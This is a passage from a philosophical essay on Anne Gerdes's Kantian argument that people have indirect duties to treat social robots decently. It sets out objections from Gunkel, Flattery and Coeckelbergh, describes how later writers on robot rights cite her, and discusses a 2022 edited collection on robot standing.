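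Flattery answers that the argument assumes robots have no moral status. If that is true, they are not "others" whom anybody could wrongly use as instruments. Gunkel would say that we should not decide in advance who counts as an other. But then his complaint relies on the relational view and gives no separate reason to reject Kant's argument.

The complaint is much stronger for dogs. A dog's pain seems an obvious reason not to beat it, and Peter Singer calls it "speciesist" to say, as Kant did, that the real reason is the effect on human beings. A robot without feelings has no pain for Kant to overlook, so his argument is more convincing for robots than for the animals he had in mind. Gerdes would face Singer's objection again if engineers built a robot that could suffer but had no rational will, because on Kant's criterion nobody could wrong it.

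Coeckelbergh also argued that indirect arguments do not avoid the problems of the properties view, because virtue ethicists must say which things we should be compassionate towards and will appeal to those things' properties to do so. Gerdes does have to claim that human beings have moral status because of what they are. But all she needs to know about the robot is how it looks and sounds to the people around it, which anyone can observe. Coeckelbergh's doubts about other minds therefore do little to weaken her argument, and his own account of moral consideration also relies on appearances.

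He also questioned how much protection such an argument provides. Being kind to one pet robot might be enough to make me compassionate, and I could then treat all the others as I liked. Svoboda's account of moral perfection contains a good answer. The duty to become morally better is what Kant calls an imperfect duty, which sets a goal and leaves us some choice about how to pursue it. Turning down a chance to volunteer at an animal shelter is not blameworthy, because there are other ways to become a better person, but torturing animals for fun works against the goal. Similarly, one robot may be enough for practising kindness, but cruelty to the others would still violate the duty.

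### Should we build such robots at all?

Flattery accepts that the argument gives some reason for legal protection, and that property law would not be enough because it lets people destroy robots they own. But Flattery argues that if robots that seem sentient threaten human beings by tempting us into cruelty, building fewer of them would be more effective than building many and giving them rights. Flattery proposes a design principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which robots that deal with people should, other things being equal, seem as little sentient as possible.

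Flattery's principle is stricter than asking designers to be honest. Margaret Boden and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, so that its maker cannot exploit vulnerable users. A see-through panel that shows the circuits might meet their requirement but not Flattery's, because people may still react to the cries of a robot whose circuits they can see. However, Flattery's principle does not forbid every machine that somebody might grow fond of. People have treated robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and in the 1970s many people kept pet rocks.

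Gerdes has more reason than most to accept the principle, because her two worries favor opposite ways of treating robots. Cruelty to lifelike robots may make people callous, but kindness may lead people to believe that the robots have minds. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson partly shares the second worry, arguing that treating robots like people diverts care and resources from human beings and that robots should therefore have no rights. A Kantian can reduce the conflict by forbidding cruelty without requiring affection, but a robot that did not plead or chat would largely avoid both dangers.

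A robot like Paro, however, is built to seem alive. Flattery allows exceptions for strong enough moral reasons, so a care home could keep its Paro if the comfort it gave the residents outweighed the risk.

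## How later writers on robot rights used the paper

Flattery lists Gerdes among the defenders of Kant's indirect argument, and Basaglia rejects her use of section 17. Other writers on robot rights also mention her paper for what it takes from Kant. Those who describe it leave out her objection to the relational view.

### What citing authors say about Gerdes

In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), Harris and Anthis review the literature on whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration. They include Gerdes's paper in their references, and an appendix hosted by the Sentience Institute summarizes it in two sentences, along with the other works their search found. Its inclusion shows that the paper is on the topic, but isn't evidence of influence.

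The first sentence of the summary repeats the end of Gerdes's abstract almost word for word, and the second reports Kant's view that cruelty and destruction concern a duty to oneself. A reader of this entry alone would learn that her framework "also holds a relational perspective", but not that she argues against the relational turn. The entry also combines two of Kant's remarks. He wrote "always only a duty of the human being to himself" about gratitude to an old horse or dog, although he thought cruelty violated a duty to oneself too.

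The appendix is more useful for comparing Gerdes with other writers, though its summaries do not connect any of them to her. According to the Sentience Institute, Friedman (2019) combines a "human perspective" with a "relational account", and argues for rights that would shield robots from certain kinds of treatment in order to protect "the moral fibre and quality of human societies". Gerdes would approve of that purpose. But for Friedman it matters whether people view robots as conscious, not whether robots are conscious, and Gerdes would object that this encourages people to forget the "as if".

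Birhane and van Dijk (2020) also think that human life is deeply social, and they conclude that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights. They argue that the debate takes attention away from more urgent ethical problems. Gerdes is less dismissive, since she thinks there are moral reasons to treat robots well, but all three put human relationships first.

Gordon (2020), drawing partly on Kant, concludes that robots would be entitled to moral rights once they could reason morally and make moral decisions, regardless of public opinion. Gerdes's human-centred framework does not obviously allow this conclusion. Kant's criterion is a rational will, which need not be human. A consistent Kantian would therefore owe direct duties to a robot that had one, and Gerdes could keep her framework human-centred only by adding a further premise.

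Herman Tavani, who argued in 2018 that social robots can be moral patients, names Gerdes and Gunkel as others who make the case for considering robots as moral patients. He distinguishes the three by the philosophers they rely on. Gerdes uses Kant, Gunkel uses Levinas, and Tavani uses Hans Jonas, who proposed an ethics of responsibility for a technological age.

This description misclassifies Gerdes if a moral patient is a being that others can wrong, since her Kantian argument does not say that we can wrong a robot. Tavani would be right if "moral patient" meant anything that we have a moral reason to treat in one way rather than another. Gerdes and Gunkel would then agree that robots can be moral patients, but a houseplant that someone has promised to water would also be one. They would still disagree about whether the reason can come from the robot's side of the relation.

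Gunkel has done the most to spread the relational view. His *Robot Rights* was the first book devoted entirely to robot rights, according to *The History of AI Rights Research*. He later used "The Relational Turn" as the title of a chapter in a collection on social robots and the good life. Where he introduces the phrase, he refers to philosophers in the continental tradition and in feminist studies of science and technology, then quotes Coeckelbergh's 2010 article, but does not mention Gerdes. *The History of AI Rights Research* identifies Coeckelbergh's article as the first to use the term "social-relational".

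Gerdes's objection does bear on Gunkel's claim in the chapter that experiments have confirmed that people respond morally to something before they settle what it is. His evidence includes the work of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to other people, whatever they know about the machine. He also cites studies in which people felt empathy for robots being abused.

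Like the iCat experiment, these studies show how people respond to robots, which Gerdes already accepts. They do not show that such responses are a good guide to how we should treat robots, and it is hard to see how any experiment could show that.

### Coeckelbergh's "Kantian dog"

Coeckelbergh has since moved closer to Gerdes's position. He criticised indirect arguments in 2010, but in a paper published online in 2020 and in print in 2021 he offers four of his own. He does not cite Gerdes, and he credits the comparison with Kant to Kate Darling and to a suggestion in his own 2010 article, so he reached this position independently of her.

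Coeckelbergh makes the change because the relational view has a gap. It can explain how somebody comes to care about a teddy bear or a robot, but he admits that such caring does not seem to justify giving the bear moral standing. He therefore leaves open whether robots have any standing of their own and looks for reasons that concern humans. This is also why Lima and colleagues could read him as giving robots indirect standing.

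The model for his arguments is a man in Kant's lectures who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living, and who thereby damages his own character. A robot is a "Kantian dog" if we suppose that it has no moral standing of its own, or that we know nothing about whether it does. Coeckelbergh argues that we should still give it indirect standing if at least one of four conditions holds:

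1. Other people would regard someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person.
2. A user has become attached to the robot and feels empathy for it.
3. The robot takes part in an activity with human beings, and it is desirable or necessary that the activity continue.
4. A user seriously doubts whether the robot lacks moral standing.

The first condition comes closest to Gerdes's position, but Coeckelbergh makes it relational, since he thinks that whether an act is virtuous depends partly on how other people judge it. The condition applies to the man with the hammer even though he is alone in his house, because it concerns what others would think if they knew. But if all his neighbours smashed robots for fun, they would think no worse of him, and the condition would no longer protect his robot. On a Kantian view, the neighbours may all be damaging their own characters, and their agreement would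 not excuse any of them.

Coeckelbergh's second argument is that we should not mistreat a robot if someone is fond of it, out of respect for that person. For example, a visitor should not hit a care robot that comforts a patient, because the patient's feelings deserve respect. Gerdes could accept this for the grandfather and his Paro, since the Formula of Humanity requires the visitor to respect the grandfather. The visitor would then owe the duty to the grandfather, whereas Gerdes's main argument concerns a duty to oneself. Coeckelbergh's argument also does little to protect a robot from its owner. It does not apply if the man with the hammer has stopped caring about his robot and nobody else is fond of it.

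The argument from collaboration relies on benefits to human beings. Coeckelbergh compares the robot to a dog that a child plays with or that guides a blind person. Harming the dog would be wrong at least because the child or the blind person would lose something. Gerdes has no reason to deny this, but the argument makes a robot's protection depend on its continuing usefulness. Kant's gratitude to an old horse is for past service, and the dog in his lectures is shot because it is no longer useful, so the third condition would not protect it.

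These three arguments let people keep the "as if" in mind. Coeckelbergh says that they hold whether or not the robot's feelings are an illusion, because they depend only on what people do and experience. A person can respect a widow's attachment to her robot while being certain that the robot does not return it. Gerdes's fear that people will come to believe the robot has a mind is still a reason to be careful about encouraging attachment, but it is not an objection to the arguments.

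In his fourth argument, Coeckelbergh recommends caution because people have made terrible mistakes about the moral standing of other human beings and of animals. He holds that one user's doubt is enough to give a robot some standing, although others may question it, and that widespread agreement would justify more. The widow who wonders whether her robot gets lonely would meet this condition. Her wondering, which Gerdes sees as the first sign of a mistake, is for Coeckelbergh a reason to give the robot moral standing.

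It is also doubtful whether this last argument is indirect. Coeckelbergh calls it indirect because it starts from a human being's doubt. But if we could wrong the robot after all, a mistake would mainly harm the robot. A doctor who gives a patient an antibiotic for a possible infection is acting on a possible fact about the patient, even though the uncertainty is the doctor's. The argument is closer to Sebo's argument from the probability of sentience. Coeckelbergh himself says he does not see how robots could have direct moral standing, so his own doubt would presumably add very little protection for them.

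The household case, then, depends mainly on the first condition. The man has ended the collaboration, may no longer be attached to the robot, and knows that a machine is producing the words. The remaining objection is that a decent person would not behave like this, and Gerdes's argument leads to the same objection.

They differ more about human beings. Indirect arguments depend on someone whose moral standing is already established, and Kant bases that standing on the dignity of persons. Coeckelbergh thinks it inconsistent to question the standing of animals and robots while taking our own for granted. He suggests that a working view of human beings, based on shared experience and open to revision, is enough to support the four arguments.

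Coeckelbergh even applies these indirect reasons to human beings, as a second line of defence. Propaganda might persuade a citizen that some group of people are less than human. When she meets one of them, she might begin to feel that she owes this person something and doubt what she has learned. Coeckelbergh argues that her doubt or empathy would give her a reason to protect the person even before she accepts that they have full moral standing. He personally believes that we must always treat human beings well because they are human, and offers the indirect reasons in addition.

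The example is somewhat persuasive, because a person in danger is better off with a protector who has doubts than with none. But a committed racist may feel neither doubt nor empathy, and then the second and fourth conditions give no protection. Under Gerdes's Kantian framework, he would still be wronging the person in front of him. Her position has the advantage that this judgment does not depend on his feelings, although, as Coeckelbergh would point out, the judgment alone will not stop him.

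### The 2022 collection

Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel returned to the subject as editors of *Should Robots Have Standing?*. The title adapts Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?*, in which he argued for legal rights for natural objects. In their editorial, they start from a 2016 draft report for the European Parliament, which suggested that the law might need to treat some robots as "electronic persons". They ask when, if ever, it would be necessary to give robots and similar systems some level of moral or legal standing.

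The editors sort the fifteen articles under four headings: legal personality, public opinion, suffering, and relational ethics. Indirect duties have no separate heading. The article closest to Gerdes's concern with the human side is by Mois Navon, who draws on the Jewish philosopher Maimonides and ancient laws of slavery. Gunkel and colleagues describe Navon as more interested in the moral position of a robot servant's master than in the servant's legal status.

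One passage in the editorial, which Gerdes also signed, comes close to the change of wording she had warned about. The editors write that users respond to social robots "as if they were another socially situated entity". In the next sentence they drop the "if" and write that robots occupy positions where we respond to them "as another socially significant Other". This shows how easily the qualification can be lost, although the second sentence still describes only how people respond and how robots appear, and so does not assert that robots have minds.

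Several of the articles also provide evidence that Gerdes could use. People often explain another person's behaviour by that person's underlying attitudes and overlook the situation. Autumn and Chad Edwards tested whether people do the same with robots. According to the editorial, participants did so even when the robot's behaviour was coerced. Gunkel and colleagues present the result as support for relational ethics, because it shows people responding to robots as social beings. It equally supports Gerdes's premise that people who deal with robots socially tend to credit them with states of mind. Participants may still have said things about a robot's attitudes that they would not believe on reflection.

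Banks, whose article bears on the same premise, asked people to imagine how humans might treat robots well or badly. Banks suggests that a robot's perceived moral patiency depends on whether people maintain or weaken the boundary between humans and machines. Some participants imagined good treatment as affirming that the robot was a person. If people behave as they do in these stories, kindness to robots may be hard to separate from belief in their personhood. Gerdes's middle course of treating robots decently without illusion would then be difficult to follow. Banks also cites a study by Ward and colleagues, which suggests that seeing something suffer can lead people to infer that it has a mind.

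A survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter suggests otherwise. They asked adults in the United States to assume that AI systems were sentient, and only about a third were likely to favour giving such systems personhood and legal standing. However, the survey concerned legal protection, and people may let a robot compete with their friends for attention without wanting it to have legal standing.

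Oliver Quick argues that people experience their empathy with social robots as an ethical encounter, and that we therefore owe such robots a minimal level of moral consideration, a conclusion Gerdes had resisted. The editors place this article under relational ethics, which they call a "recent and promising" alternative to looking at properties. They describe Sætra's article, which Gerdes reviewed for the journal, as "an important counterpoint".

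The word "promising" does not establish that Gerdes had accepted the relational view, because all three editors approved the text and two of them had spent years defending that view. The editors also say that they do not mean to promote any one solution. They do not say where they disagree, and Gerdes neither repeats nor withdraws her objection in the editorial. The editorial shows that by 2022 she thought the relational view deserved a hearing, which her decision to write a paper against it had already suggested.
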